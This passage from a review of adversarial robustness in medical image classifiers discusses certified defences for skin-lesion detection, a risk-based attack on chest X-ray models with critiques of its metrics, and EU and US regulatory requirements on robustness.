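| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

The accuracies are all within three percentage points of each other, but the share of malignant lesions detected ranges from 0.8% to 41.3%. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about one in six test images was malignant, so a model that labeled every image benign would be about 83% accurate, and SmoothMix behaves almost exactly like that model. This is the clearest published example of the problem seen in the 2021 skin results, where the 80.2% accuracy equaled the benign share of the test set.

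Weighting the malignant images almost doubled the guaranteed share for SmoothAdv but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Margin-CS does better still. It adds a loss term that increases the guaranteed radius r of images where r is between zero and a chosen target, and scales this term by how serious the error is. However, it still misses 59% of malignant lesions, which no clinic would accept. The guarantee also covers only small changes. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm about twelve times this limit.

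#### Weak classes and patient groups

The same approach can protect a class that is unusually easy to attack. On CIFAR-10, Xin and colleagues picked a class with a high error rate. Margin-CS guaranteed robustness for 54.8% of that class's images, compared with 27.3% for the best unweighted method, with no loss of overall accuracy. An older method, from *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), did almost as well as Margin-CS at preventing one confusion between two classes (92.4% against 93.5%), but its overall accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 80.9% for Margin-CS. The older method is also too slow for large medical images.

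An average can also conceal unequal robustness between groups of patients. If 900 of the 1,000 patients above belong to one group and 100 to another, a model could make 90 errors in the large group and 60 in the small one. Its robust accuracy would be 85% overall, but 90% for the large group and 40% for the small one. Xin and colleagues break down their skin results by benign and malignant lesions but not by light and dark skin, and the mammogram results are broken down only by cancer and no cancer. These studies therefore do not show whether adversarial training protects patient groups equally. A developer can test this for a given model by reporting sensitivity under attack for each group, if the test set includes enough ill patients from each.

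### Clinical risk on chest X-rays

A chest X-ray model with 18 possible findings can make many more kinds of error than a skin model, and some matter far more than others. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that a robustness test should account for these differences in importance. Confusing two diseases that have the same treatment does less harm than confusing two that have different treatments. Some diseases often occur together, so mistaking one for the other is less surprising. Radiologists also disagree with each other, so one may accept an answer that another considers an adversarial error.

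A review of 16 earlier papers on attacks against chest X-ray models found that all 16 used a single collection of X-rays, nine reduced the task to two classes, and only five considered an attacker without full access to the model. Only two, including the 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, tested a strong defence.

Their own tests covered seven models and three collections. To allow for several diseases and uncertain labels, they replaced accuracy with k-accuracy, the overlap between the k most probable true labels and the k most probable predicted ones, divided by k. They also designed an attack that aims for clinically implausible answers:

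1. Count how often each pair of diseases appears together in ChestX-ray14.
2. Invert and normalise the counts, so that rare pairs get high values.
3. Find the disease that the model considers most probable on the clean image.
4. Run PGD to raise the model's scores for diseases that rarely accompany it.

The table gives results on ChestX-ray14 images for the six models that share one architecture, with 25-step PGD at 1/255 as the ordinary attack.

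| Training images | Top-1, ordinary attack | Top-3, ordinary attack | Top-1, risk-based attack | Top-3, risk-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.8% | 21.4% | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% | 0.2% | 16.5% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 27.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| First three combined | 4.8% | 32.1% | 3.0% | 11.1% |

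The models rank differently depending on the measure. The model trained on ChestX-ray14 ranks first on top-1 accuracy under the ordinary attack but only fourth on top-3 accuracy. The risk-based attack lowers nearly every score, and none of the usual error measures correlate with the study's measure of risk. The researchers conclude that a hospital could choose a different model depending on which measure it trusts.

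The scores may be unreliable. ChestX-ray14 labels are zeros and ones, so an X-ray with one finding has 17 labels tied for second place, and the formula does not determine which of them belong in the true top three. An X-ray with no findings has no true top label. The ChestX-ray14 model's top-1 accuracy was 15.7% to 15.8% under perturbations made on the other five models, barely above the 13.8% under direct attack, although transferred attacks are usually much weaker. Its accuracy may have been low before any attack, but Ghamizi and colleagues report no clean top-1 accuracy for comparison. In one test, top-1 accuracy also rose from 3.8% to 8.1% when the perturbation budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, which they take as a sign that 25 steps were too few.

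How rarely two diseases appear together is also a poor measure of the harm of confusing them. They may seldom appear together because one of them is rare, as hernia is in ChestX-ray14. And an attack that replaces a collapsed lung with a finding that often accompanies it would count as low-risk, though the patient may need treatment within minutes. A table in which clinicians rate the harm of each missed or false finding would fit the paper's argument better than its own formula does. Where radiologists disagree about an image, a tester could count the model's answer as an error only if most of them reject it.

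### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. A diagnostic model is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale.

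These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties. According to the law firm Cooley, the date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same new date for AI in products under EU safety legislation.

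U.S. law requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists deliberately altered inputs among the threats makers should consider, but such guidance is only a recommendation.

Neither Article 15 nor the draft guidance names an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum sensitivity under attack.
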